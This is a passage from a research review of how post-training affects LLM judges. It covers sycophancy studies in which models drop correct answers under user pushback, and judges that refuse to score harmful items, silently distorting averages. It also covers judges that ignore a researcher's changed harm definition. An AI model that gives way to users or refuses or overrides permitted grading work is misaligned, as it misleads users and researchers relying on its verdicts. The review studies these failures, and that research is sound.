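| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Perez | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
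| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

By the end of SFT, sycophancy had risen by 27 to 35 points on ELEPHANT and by 8 to 20 on Perez. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. However, SmolLM3 had already reached 96 percent on Perez before SFT, after mid-training on reasoning data. For OLMo 3, the largest increase on Perez came last, during reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

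Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) blame preference data instead in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*. They took 1,000 questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then challenged the answers. Eleven of the challenges named no alternative answer and six named a wrong one. The table shows the percentage of answers that each checkpoint abandoned.

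| Challenge | Model | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alternative | OLMo 3 7B | 12.5 | 31.6 | 33.0 |
| No alternative | Tülu 3 8B | 11.4 | 7.0 | 5.3 |
| Wrong alternative | OLMo 3 7B | 97.5 | 96.7 | 94.5 |
| Wrong alternative | Tülu 3 8B | 71.4 | 61.2 | 65.7 |

OLMo 3's tendency to give way seems to come from the two Qwen models, one large and one small, that wrote the answers in much of its preference data. The large model, which wrote the chosen answers, gave way to 13.6 percent of the challenges that offered no alternative, and the small one gave way to 0.6 percent. Training on these pairs alone raised OLMo 3's rate to between 35 and 38 percent. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers lowered it to 0.6 percent but badly damaged accuracy, so the swap is not a remedy. Across 15 pairs of teacher models, the logarithm of the ratio between the two teachers' rates explained 76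 percent of the variation in the student model's rate.

Only 11 conversations in the data, or 0.004 percent, involved a user correcting a fact, and in those the chosen answer never wrongly gave in. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible did not reduce the effect. DPO apparently taught OLMo 3 many small differences between the two teachers, including one that was not visible in the training examples. Imitating the chosen answers alone raised the rate only to 21.3 percent.

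These results conflict less than the titles suggest. The two studies have two models in common, and both found that preference training made OLMo 3 more likely to give way and Tülu 3 less likely. Yao and colleagues found the same decrease in Tülu 3. When Blank and colleagues retrained Tülu 3 with preference data from the two Qwen models, its rate of giving way rose to 27 percent. The effect of preference training therefore depends on the data as well as the method.

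The kind of challenge explains much of the remaining difference. SycEval's challenges name a wrong answer, often with invented supporting evidence. In the other study, OLMo 3 already gave way to nearly all challenges that named an alternative answer after SFT, so DPO could hardly make it worse. DPO had a large effect only when the challenge named no alternative. Blank and colleagues tested no base models, so they cannot show how much SFT had already increased the tendency to give way.

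### What the base-model scores mean

Base models got the highest sycophancy scores in SycEval, but the prompts may have produced this result. When a challenge came after an answer, the base models read a transcript that ended with "Revised Answer:", which invites a change. Any switch from a right answer to a wrong one counted as sycophancy, even if the model didn't adopt the user's answer. Half of the challenges came before the question, where base models are known to defer.

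The effect of SFT also differed by subject. On mathematics, all three models abandoned fewer correct answers after SFT, and Tülu 3's rate fell from 55 to 28 percent. On medical questions, all three abandoned more, and Tülu 3's rate rose from 61 to 80 percent. SFT also changed how many questions the models got right in each subject, which affected the overall rates. Tülu 3's overall rate fell from 59 to 51 percent, but with the base model's mix of subjects it would have risen to about 62 percent.

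Incoherent answers affect the other benchmarks. On ELEPHANT's advice questions, Yang and colleagues scored base models only on their coherent replies, which made up 15 to 48 percent of all replies. In a separate test, models judged whether the writer of a post was in the wrong. Readers of each post had already decided that the writer was. SmolLM3's base model sided with the writer in 0.2 percent of cases and OLMo 3's in 99.7 percent, because each gave almost every post the same label. SFT lowered OLMo 3's figure to 88 percent, which could be mistaken for a reduction in sycophancy.

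Each Perez prompt is a first-person text in which someone describes their views and then asks a question, followed by "Answer:". A base model that picks the opinion that matches those views may be predicting what that person would say next. Base models' scores of 71 or 72 percent are therefore weak evidence of deference.

Yang and colleagues also searched the training data for sycophancy, using a direction in the models' activations. The highest-scoring datasets all came from SFT, but the top two for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 included word problems about a Mr. Johnson weighing his cows or taking his children to the pool. The direction probably responds to named people and a pleasant tone as well as to sycophancy. Other models that had already gone through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so SFT may pass on an effect of that training.

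### Updating on evidence, and compliance

Changing an answer after hearing from a reliable source can be good judgement. Suppose a question has four options, and a source names the right one with probability r and otherwise picks a wrong one at random. If the source's errors are independent of the judge's, the ideal push towards the named option is

ln( 3r / (1 − r) )

If a source is right 90 percent of the time, its claim should produce a push of 3.3 toward the option it names. If the source is guessing, the push should be zero. If it is right only 10 percent of the time, the push should be −1.1, which counts against that option.

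None of the 7- or 8-billion-parameter models that Yao and colleagues tested met this standard. All of them shifted towards an option named by a stranger "who gets these things wrong almost every time". The sentence "One of the listed options is X", which endorses nothing, had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. Much of the apparent deference is therefore a response to seeing the option's letter. Post-training helped somewhat, because only post-trained models gave the unreliable stranger clearly less weight than a bare mention of the option. In Qwen2.5's assistants with 14 billion parameters or more, this difference was about 4 in log-odds.

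The ideal push doesn't depend on how firmly the judge holds its answer, so firm answers should survive claims that overturn weak ones. They roughly did when the claim came before the question. In conversation, though, the Mistral assistant gave up nearly all of its firmest answers, which Yao and colleagues call compliance. Its typical gap in the chat format was at least 14. If that gap still applied when the user replied, overturning it would require odds of more than a million to one in the user's favour. Qwen2.5's assistant was an exception, giving up nearly all its least firm answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

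Another test is whether a model accepts true corrections more readily than false ones. SycEval uses both kinds, and some versions of each include invented support. The first figure in the table is the percentage of right answers that a model abandoned after a false correction, and the second is the percentage of wrong answers that it fixed after a true one. All the questions in the table are medical.

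| Model | Base | SFT | Preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 66 / 66 | 86 / 86 | 84 / 82 | 80 / 86 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 84 / 63 | 87 / 85 | 82 / 77 | 82 / 80 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 61 / 61 | 80 / 85 | 70 / 82 | 72 / 85 |

SFT made SmolLM3 accept both true and false corrections more often, and by the same amount, as a lower threshold for agreeing would. After preference training, Tülu 3 distinguished them better, accepting fewer false corrections and almost as many true ones. Models are probably less confident in their wrong answers, so they could accept true corrections more often than false ones even without any ability to assess them. This makes OLMo 3's nearly equal acceptance rates look worse.

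### Judges who know what the user thinks

In most of these experiments, the model answers questions rather than grading work. *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) comes closer to grading. It paired each tested model's answers with conflicting answers from another model. In one condition, a user replied to the model's answer with the conflicting one. In the other, the model saw both answers at once and chose the more accurate one. Assistants including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3 were more likely to choose the conflicting answer when a user gave it in conversation. Casual remarks also swayed them more than formal critiques, even when the remarks gave almost no reasons.

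The opposing answer was sometimes right, so switching more readily does not by itself mean worse judgement. But the content was the same in both conditions, and an impartial judge would not give it more weight because a user had said it. Someone who wants a second opinion on a disputed mark would therefore do better to submit both positions in a new conversation, without saying which one is theirs.

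Longer arguments seem to make the problem worse. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had simulated users discuss 38 mostly contested topics with 13 assistants over five turns. The assistants mirrored the user at a median rate of 50 percent when users asked for the assistant's opinion and 79 percent when users argued their own side. Many of these topics have no agreed answer, so the result is clearer evidence of instability than of error.

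Flattery can also distort feedback on work. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) includes a rubric for praise that exceeds what the user's contribution deserves, such as strong approval of trivial or incorrect work. However, a model could praise an essay too warmly and still score it accurately. As noted earlier, LLM evaluators also prefer answers that agree with the user more often than people do, but that finding is about how they judge other models' replies, not users' work.

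None of these studies follows a grader through its training stages while varying only the user's stated opinion. Such a test could give every checkpoint the same essays with known marks, telling it in turn that the user thinks the essay is good, thinks it is poor, or has no view. Applied to the grader's marks, the gap and push would then show whether training had changed how the grader assesses the essay or only how much it defers to the user.

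## Refusal training and judgements of sensitive material

Language models used as judges often have to assess harmful material. Moderators ask them whether a comment is hateful, and researchers ask them whether another model's answer was dangerous. Refusal training teaches models to decline requests about many of the same subjects, so it could affect these judgements even when no user has expressed an opinion.

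A judge might decline to give a verdict, apply a stricter threshold, or become worse at telling harmful cases from harmless ones. The requests a model refuses can differ from those it recognises as harmful. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) cites earlier work suggesting that a model may comply with a request while still representing it as harmful.

### When a judge declines to answer

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) ran into refusals when they needed a language model to grade other models' responses to sensitive prompts. Their dataset covers English and ten African languages, and pairs harmful prompts with harmless ones about the same situation. For example, one prompt asks for a phishing email that pretends to come from a refugee agency in Goma, and its harmless counterpart asks how to register a charity there. In a pilot, up to 70 percent of the judgements on harmful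 prompts in African languages failed or were blocked. The table gives the share of judgements still missing after up to three retries.

| Judge | English, harmless | English, harmful | African languages, harmless | African languages, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.4% | 62.9% | 10.8% | 70.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0% | 5.2% | 0% | 36.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |

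Claude Fable 5 gave no verdict for most of the harmful prompts, even though the task was only to assess an existing response. Gemini failed to give a verdict on harmful prompts seven times as often in African languages as in English, so using it to compare the two would have meant comparing different selections of prompts. Azime and colleagues chose GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge because it almost always answered. People who checked samples of its labels in three languages agreed with at least 87 percent of them.

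When a model refuses to score an item, the missing score is easy to overlook. Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, used Claude to score Brazilian Portuguese models on a benchmark with six safety items. Claude never scored two of the six, whatever the tested model had answered. Each time, the provider's software returned a normal response that gave refusal as the reason for stopping. No error appeared, and the average covered four items instead of six. The same gap affected eight earlier sets of results from the project.

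A missing verdict may not result from refusal training, because providers may also run separate filters on a model's inputs and outputs. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) found that DeepSeek refused in words when prompted in English but returned an error code when prompted in Chinese. Refusals in words can also have causes unrelated to refusal training. In the study's first round, length was the stated reason for 103 of GPT-4.1's 166 apparent refusals. Azime and colleagues count failed and blocked judgements together, and Menezes and colleagues attribute Claude's refusals to a safety layer in the provider's interface, so neither result shows how often the model itself declined.

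### How missing verdicts distort a comparison

Claude Fable 5 received 576 harmful and 370 harmless prompts in African languages, and gave verdicts on 168 of the harmful prompts and 330 of the harmless ones. Dropping the missing verdicts therefore reduced the share of harmful prompts from 61 percent of the original set to 34 percent of the scored one.

Suppose this judge grades two models. Model A responds well to 90 percent of harmless prompts and 50 percent of harmful ones, while model B responds well to 70 percent of harmless prompts and 75 percent of harmful ones. If the missing cases are otherwise typical, the results are as follows.

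| | All 946 prompts | The 498 scored prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 66% | 77% |
| Model B | 73% | 72% |

Model B is better on the full set of prompts, but model A does better on the ones the judge scored, even though all the judge's verdicts were correct.

Averaging the scores for harmful and harmless prompts separately, then combining the two averages in the prompts' original proportions, would restore the correct order. But this works only if the missing cases in each group resemble the scored ones, and they may not. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models asked to rewrite hate speech without the toxicity wrongly refused texts that were generally more toxic than the dataset average. If judges decline in the same way, the cases they score are the milder ones.

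Reweighting can't correct for items that never receive a score. On the four scored safety items, the final model that Menezes and colleagues trained averaged 9.00 and a competitor, Tucano2-qwen, averaged 9.75. Scores run from 1 to 10, so including the two unscored items could put the first average anywhere from 6.3 to 9.3 and the second anywhere from 6.8 to 9.8. The ranking could plausibly reverse, because on a separate test of 218 harmful requests the first model refused 97 percent and Tucano2-qwen only 71 percent. Menezes and colleagues recommend reporting how often the judge refused each item alongside the average score.

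### Strict thresholds and weak discrimination

When a judge does answer, it may flag far more than people would. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Claude Haiku labelled 1.25 million comments from news sites and flagged 22 percent as toxic. It flagged 65 percent of the comments that human raters called toxic and 19 percent of the others, which implies the raters called only about 8 percent toxic.

If the evidence follows bell curves, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.3. Raising Haiku's threshold until it flagged as many comments as the raters did would cut its false-alarm rate to about 5 percent, but it would catch only about 36 percent of the toxic comments. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, would rise only from .25 to about .31. Haiku's low threshold explains only a small part of the disagreement. Much of the rest could come from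 the human labels. People often disagree about what is toxic, and inconsistent labels would lower the measured d′ of even an excellent judge.

Extra safety training does not always make a judge strict. On AfriGuard's prompts in African languages, the specialised safety classifiers Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while other safety classifiers tended to flag harmless ones. General-purpose commercial models made far fewer errors of both kinds. A different threshold could not achieve this, because moving a threshold trades one kind of error for the other.

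In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven specialised judges on Chinese answers to risky questions. No judge both caught the largest share of unsafe answers and flagged the smallest share of safe ones. The task is difficult partly because a harmful question can receive a safe answer, such as a refusal. A judge that bases its verdict on the question instead of the answer will flag that refusal as unsafe.

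### Judges that keep to their own definition

People who use a judge may need it to apply a different definition of harm from the one it learned in training. For instance, a newspaper has to describe violence that a general-purpose chatbot might avoid. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested how well 13 judges adapt to new information and new definitions. Ten were general-purpose models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, and three had extra training as safety classifiers.

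The first experiment varied what the judges knew about a request. One dataset had 194 English requests involving slang or events from after July 2024, and another had 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, about half of which required local knowledge. The judges saw each request without an explanation, with a correct explanation of the unfamiliar term, and with an explanation that belonged to a different request. Correct explanations raised the average F1 score on the English requests by .06. F1 combines the share of unsafe requests that the judges flagged with the share of flagged requests that were unsafe. Correct explanations gave no consistent benefit in the other four languages, probably because the judges already knew most of the terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm to the scores.

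The judges kept more than 70 percent of their verdicts on the four-language set whatever explanation they received. This isn't necessarily a fault, since a judge should keep a correct verdict when the explanation supports it. They changed their verdicts more often on requests with rare words, where they probably had less relevant knowledge.

The second experiment kept the request the same and varied the definition of unsafe content. The usual definition covered five categories, including hate, self-harm and sexual content. It counted neutral information as safe, but counted more serious content, such as support for a hateful ideology, as unsafe. A mixed variant made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. A strict variant made any mention of the five categories unsafe, even a question about where to find resources on self-harm.

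On the four-language set, the variants changed the correct label for more than 15 percent of the requests, but the judges changed only about 5 percent of their verdicts. Removing the definition hardly affected accuracy under the usual labels. A standard accuracy test therefore can't show whether a judge uses the definition in its prompt, because a judge that ignored it would do about as well.

Resisting a new definition is different from disagreeing with it. Suppose judge A labels 95 of 100 requests correctly under the usual definition, and a new definition reverses the correct label for 15 of those 95. If A keeps all its verdicts, it now gets 80 right. Judge B gets only 80 right under the usual definition, but it reverses its verdict on those 15 requests and so still gets 80 right. The two are equally accurate under the new definition, but B follows the change in definition despite often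 disagreeing with the labels, while A does not respond to it. Telling them apart requires comparing each judge's verdicts under both definitions.

Resistance also involves more than a badly placed threshold. A judge could satisfy the strict variant by flagging milder cases, but no single threshold could satisfy the mixed variant, which loosens the rule for one category and tightens it for another.

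Alloula and colleagues tested whether the idea of safety itself was the obstacle by replacing the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with 2 and 1 and removing all mention of safety. On the four-language set, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often in response to the new definitions. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, first with the safety labels and then with the numbers. Guessing would give 50 percent.

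| Definition | Requests, four languages | Answers, four languages | Requests, new English terms | Answers, new English terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 67.2 → 68.1 | 72.6 → 70.8 | 66.4 → 67.5 | 65.7 → 63.8 |
| Mixed | 57.5 → 68.1 | 68.9 → 69.3 | 62.5 → 64.3 | 66.8 → 69.0 |
| Strict | 54.1 → 55.9 | 68.4 → 49.4 | 63.4 → 62.9 | 62.1 → 69.4 |

Numbered labels improved accuracy in six of the eight comparisons with a changed definition. In one of the other two, accuracy fell by 19 points to chance, so changing more verdicts can also make them less accurate. The numbered prompt also spelled out the rule for each topic separately, whereas the safety prompt relied on levels of severity, so clearer instructions may account for some of the improvement.

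The judges had less trouble when the definition of unsafe content was unrelated to ordinary ideas of harm. When only ball sports counted as unsafe, most of them correctly labelled more than 95 percent of a set of sports and general-interest texts. Two of the specialised judges, Llama Guard and Nemotron, did much worse. The third, GPT-OSS-safeguard, which had been trained with reinforcement learning to label content according to a policy, did not. What a safety classifier learns may therefore matter more than whether it has had special training.

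General-purpose judges could also be rigid. Under the ball-sports rule, requests about violence or hate count as safe, and most judges labelled them safe. But the Claude models and Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, mislabelled between 15 and 45 percent of them. Across the more realistic variants, GPT-5.2 was among the judges that adapted most and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was among those that adapted least. How much a judge adapted was not reliably related to its accuracy under the usual definition.

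Some rigidity may be intentional. If a safety filter accepted any definition in its input, an attacker could easily disable it by adding a sentence declaring weapons advice safe. This risk is a good reason for a filter to resist instructions from the people it monitors, but a poor reason for a research judge to ignore the researcher's rubric.

Alloula and colleagues suggest that safety training gave the judges firm priors about what is unsafe. The results fit this explanation, but the study included no base models to test it. It also excluded evaluations in which 2 percent or more of the outputs were missing. This removed GPT-5 nano and Llama 3 8B entirely, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from a public benchmark where content filtering left more than 10 percent of its verdicts missing. The findings therefore apply to judges that nearly always return a verdict.

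### Differences between kinds of harm and languages

LLM judges agree much more about violence than about risky advice. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges 300 answers to requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score, and 56 answers to requests involving violence, crime and similar harms. On whether an English answer was safe, Krippendorff's alpha was .60 for the violence group and −.04 for the advice group, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

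The judges gave matching verdicts on the advice in 74 percent of pairwise comparisons, but this figure is misleading. If five judges called every answer safe and the sixth called every answer unsafe, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of judges would agree, or 67 percent, even though no judge had distinguished better answers from worse ones. The actual verdicts were close to this pattern. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give such advice in regulated fields. GPT-4o Mini, which had written all the answers, gave every one of them the same safety verdict. The judges therefore seem to disagree in large part about what counts as unsafe, and the study had no human labels to check their verdicts against.

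Translation also affected the verdicts. Haiku's safety verdicts on the advice matched across six languages only 80 percent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash called one answer safe in English but called its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, though the English version lacked them too. Agreement between judges on the violence group ranged from .61 in French to .42 in Telugu. That group is much smaller because GPT-4o Mini refused to write variations of several violent requests, so the researchers had to write them by hand.

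### Comparing models with more and less refusal training

All the judges described so far were finished models, so none of these results isolates an effect of refusal training. Isolating one requires comparing versions of a model that received different amounts of refusal training.

Such comparisons show that safety training can make models refuse more requests. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares aligned and unaligned models on XSTest, a test for exaggerated refusals. The aligned Gemma 3 27B refused 15 percent of the English prompts and 21 percent of the Thai ones, while the unaligned version refused 1 percent of the English prompts and none of the Thai ones. The two versions of Llama 3.3 70B differed by only one percentage point in both languages. However, the prompts asked for help or information, not a judgement.

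*A Comprehensive Evaluation framework of Alignment Techniques for LLMs* (2025) tests judgement by asking base and instruction-tuned models whether a message is harmful. The instruction-tuned models performed well across the datasets, so their training evidently didn't stop them from recognising harm. But the two kinds of model received different prompts, and instruction tuning covers much more than refusals, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of refusal training.

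Menezes and colleagues tested this more directly by evaluating their 1.7-billion-parameter model immediately before and after refusal training. The training data consisted of 1,539 refusals, 280 helpful answers to harmless requests and 1,700 general examples. The model went from refusing between 1 and 3 percent of harmful requests to refusing 97 percent. Its average score on four classification tasks, two of them on hate speech, hardly changed, going from 45.0 to 45.1.

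Refusals can therefore change greatly without harming classification, at least in this model. The model had little skill to lose, though, since random guessing would score about 50 on two equally common classes. How much it refused also depended on the mix of training data. In a small test with 34 harmless requests, the model refused 32 percent when general examples made up a tenth of the data and 6 percent when they made up half. Menezes and colleagues did not repeat the classification tasks for each mix, so a version that refused more might have done worse on them.

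Azime and colleagues found that training on refusals can improve judgement. They fine-tuned two instruction-following models on 46,306 examples that paired harmless prompts with helpful answers and harmful prompts with refusals. Although the examples did not label prompts as safe or unsafe, one of the models, Tiny Aya Earth, became better at classifying new prompts in African languages, and its F1 score rose from 75.5 to 86.8 percent. Adding labels gave almost the same result, 86.4 percent. To learn when to refuse, a model has to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones, and this ability apparently carried over to classification.

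The second model, AfriqueQwen3.5 4B, improved from 41.8 to 82.0 percent on English prompts. A judge that gave every prompt the same label would score about 33 percent on this balanced set, so the model may already have been able to tell the prompts apart but had a badly placed threshold. The same training made it worse at naming the category of harm. It may have learned to separate prompts to answer from prompts to refuse at the expense of finer distinctions.

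These gains may not extend to material from other sources. A single language model, Grok 3, wrote the original English prompts for both training and testing, so the fine-tuned models could have learned features of its style, even though the test situations were new. Azime and colleagues also obtained the classifications by comparing the probabilities of "safe" and "unsafe". This method always produces a verdict, so it can't show whether the additional refusal training also made the models more likely to decline to judge.

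## What capability-preservation studies measure

Developers usually check whether alignment fine-tuning has damaged a model by running general benchmarks, such as tests of reading, mathematics or coding, before and after the training. A fall in the scores is an alignment tax. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, define it as

tax = max(0, J(before) − J(after))

where J is the model's average score on a chosen set of tasks. The size of the tax therefore depends on which tasks the researchers choose, and they seldom include grading other people's work.

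### InstructGPT and GPT-4

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) published the best-known early measurements in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They turned GPT-3 into an assistant, InstructGPT, using SFT on about 13,000 prompts with example replies, then RLHF with the PPO algorithm. A variant, PPO-ptx, mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning. People preferred the assistants' answers to GPT-3's by a wide margin, but scores on several public benchmarks fell. The table gives results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters, without worked examples in the prompt.

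| Task | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO-ptx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (SQuADv2, F1) | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| Reading with arithmetic (DROP, F1) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English (BLEU) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| Sentiment (SST, accuracy) | 89.8 | 90.7 | 92.0 | 90.0 |
| Entailment (RTE, accuracy) | 56.3 | 57.0 | 70.4 | 66.8 |

The tasks closest to judging are sentiment, where the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, and entailment, where it decides whether one statement follows from another. Scores on both were higher after PPO, although the reading score fell by about a third.

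Part of the reading loss may reflect style. F1 measures the word overlap between an answer and the reference answer. If the reference is "Paris", the correct reply "The capital of France is Paris" scores only .33 (after the usual removal of "the"). An assistant that answers in full sentences could therefore lose points without reading any worse.

Some of the results changed when the prompt included worked examples, which show the model the expected form of answer. On DROP, SFT lowered the score by nearly 12 points without examples but did not lower it with them (35.3 before, 35.9 after). PPO still lowered the SQuADv2 score by 18 points with examples. For the 6-billion-parameter model, PPO raised accuracy on sentiment from 62 to 82 percent without examples but lowered it from 93 to 88 percent with them. GPT-3 could evidently judge sentiment before the training but needed examples to do it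 well. A comparison of judges before and after training could likewise show a gain or a loss depending on the prompt.

A year later, OpenAI compared GPT-4 before and after post-training on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the post-trained model 74.0, and OpenAI concluded that post-training does not substantially alter the base model's capability. Scores on individual exams changed much more. They rose from 51.7 to 63.3 percent on a chemistry olympiad exam and from 57.5 to 67.5 on the quantitative part of the GRE, but fell from 90.9 to 84.1 on the SAT writing section. Some of this is probably chance, since a ten-point change on a 40-question exam is only four answers. OpenAI left out free-response questions because its sampling method probably favoured the model that followed instructions better. The average also does not reflect the worse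 calibration described earlier.

### How preservation methods work

Ouyang and colleagues trained PPO-ptx to maximise

E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) ] + γ E[ log π(t) ]

Here x is a training prompt, y the model's reply, r the reward, π the model in training, π₀ the SFT model it started from, and t a passage of pretraining text. The β term is the usual penalty for moving away from π₀, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The γ term rewards the model for continuing to predict pretraining text well.

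In tests on a model with 1.3 billion parameters, raising the KL penalty coefficient β to 100 times its default did not restore the scores on SQuADv2 and DROP, and it greatly reduced the reward. Replay restored both scores with little loss of reward, although gaps remained in the largest model. A likely reason the penalty failed is that it applies only to replies to the training prompts, more than 96 percent of which were in English. It would do little to protect translation from French, for example.

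How far a model drifts from its starting point still seems to matter. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the amount a model forgets depends on its KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task. Reinforcement learning on the model's own answers caused less forgetting than SFT that reached similar performance, because it tended to find solutions close to the original model. This is compatible with the InstructGPT result, since drift may predict how much a model forgets even if a penalty on drift can't prevent all of the forgetting.

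Weight averaging needs no change to the training itself. It combines the weights from before and after RLHF:

θ = (1 − a) · θ₀ + a · θ₁

The value of a sets the blend of the two models, from only the old model at 0 to only the new one at 1. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (2023) compares this blending with many other methods on OpenLLaMA 3B and finds that it gives the best trade-off between alignment and forgetting. Using a different a for each layer improves the trade-off further. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) lists translation, reading comprehension and question answering among the abilities that RLHF reduced in that work, and notes that a slight loss remained after mitigation.

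Sun and colleagues instead alter each training step. They compute one gradient, g_s, for the safety objective and another, g_r, for reasoning tasks. If the two point in conflicting directions (their inner product is negative), a step that improves safety makes reasoning worse. The method then removes the conflicting part:

g̃_s = g_s − [ min(0, ⟨g_s, g_r⟩) / ‖g_r‖² ] · g_r

Suppose a model has two weights, its reasoning gradient g_r is (1, 0), and its safety gradient g_s is (−1, 2). The inner product is −1, so the correction removes the component of g_s that would harm reasoning, leaving (0, 2). This is guaranteed to protect reasoning only for small steps, and only on the tasks used to compute g_r. If those are mathematics and coding problems, the method does nothing to keep an essay's length or its author's opinion from biasing the model's evaluation.

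### Safety training in reasoning models

Recent work on the alignment tax has focused on reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies. They compared two datasets: DirectRefusal, in which each reply was a short fixed thought followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, in which the replies contained long reasoning. Training on DirectRefusal cut the share of harmful answers from 60 percent to 1 percent, compared with 31 percent for SafeChain, but it damaged reasoning far more.

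Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected the damage came from training on another model's wording. They had the 7-billion-parameter s1.1 rewrite the safety data in its own words, then trained it on the result. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning on safety, mathematics, coding and general problems together, with the gradient correction described above. The table gives the average benchmark score before and after each kind of training.

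| Model | Safety training | Benchmarks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 32B | DirectRefusal | AIME24, GPQA, MATH500 | 63.4 | 32.5 |
| s1.1 32B | SafeChain | AIME24, GPQA, MATH500 | 63.4 | 56.3 |
| s1.1 7B | DirectRefusal | GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro | 57.8 | 18.5 |
| s1.1 7B | DirectRefusal, reworded | GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro | 57.8 | 48.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 7B | SAVeR² | AIME24, MATH500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval, MMLU | 65.5 | 64.8 |
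| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 14B | SAVeR² | AIME24, MATH500, LiveCodeBench, HumanEval, MMLU | 73.3 | 73.8 |

Training on the reworded data produced nearly as many safe replies as training on the original wording (96 percent against 99.5 percent), so most of the tax on the 7B model came from how the examples were written, not from learning to refuse. When Xie and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights on the reworded data, safe replies rose from 38 to 99 percent and the reasoning average did not fall.

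Some of the low scores also look more like failures to answer than lost knowledge. After training on a third dataset, R1-ACT, s1.1 7B scored 4.3 percent on MMLU-Pro, where most questions have ten options and random guessing would score about 10 percent. A model that had only lost knowledge would score higher. s1.1 7B may have run past the 5,000-token limit or answered in a format the scorer could not read.

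Average scores were stable under SAVeR², but the 7B model's score on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, fell from 39.8 to 33.7 while its MMLU score rose. The training included mathematics and coding problems, which may have offset some damage. Without the gradient correction, the model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 lower on LiveCodeBench, modest differences that could partly be due to chance.

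*Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) finds a similarly uneven effect when it varies the strength of alignment with a general reward for helpful, honest and harmless replies. At the stronger setting, Qwen2.5 7B's score fell from 82.2 to 65.5 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 71.4 to 69.3 on MMLU, but rose from 56.4 to 61.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions. Llama 3.1 8B lost only 2.3 points on GSM8K.

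### A judgement hidden in the refusal scores

None of these studies asked a model to grade an answer or choose the better of two. The closest task is deciding whether to refuse, since a good model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones that resemble them. Sun and colleagues report how often several 7B models reply safely to harmful requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. Counting the first as hits and the second as false alarms gives a rough d′, a measure of how well a model distinguishes the two kinds of request.

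| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests | Refusals of harmless requests | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 52% | 5% | 1.7 |
| RealSafe-R1 | 97% | 65% | 1.5 |
| SAVeR², without harmless training requests | 99% | 48% | 2.4 |
| SAVeR², with harmless training requests | 96% | 22% | 2.5 |

RealSafe-R1, a model with a different kind of safety training, seems to have become safer only by refusing more requests, both harmful and harmless. SAVeR² also refused more, but distinguished better between the two. This comparison is approximate, because the harmful and harmless requests come from different tests and a reply can be safe without being a refusal. Still, RealSafe-R1 and SAVeR² would look about equal on a safety score alone, and a reasoning benchmark would not measure the difference.

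### Why benchmark scores say little about impartiality

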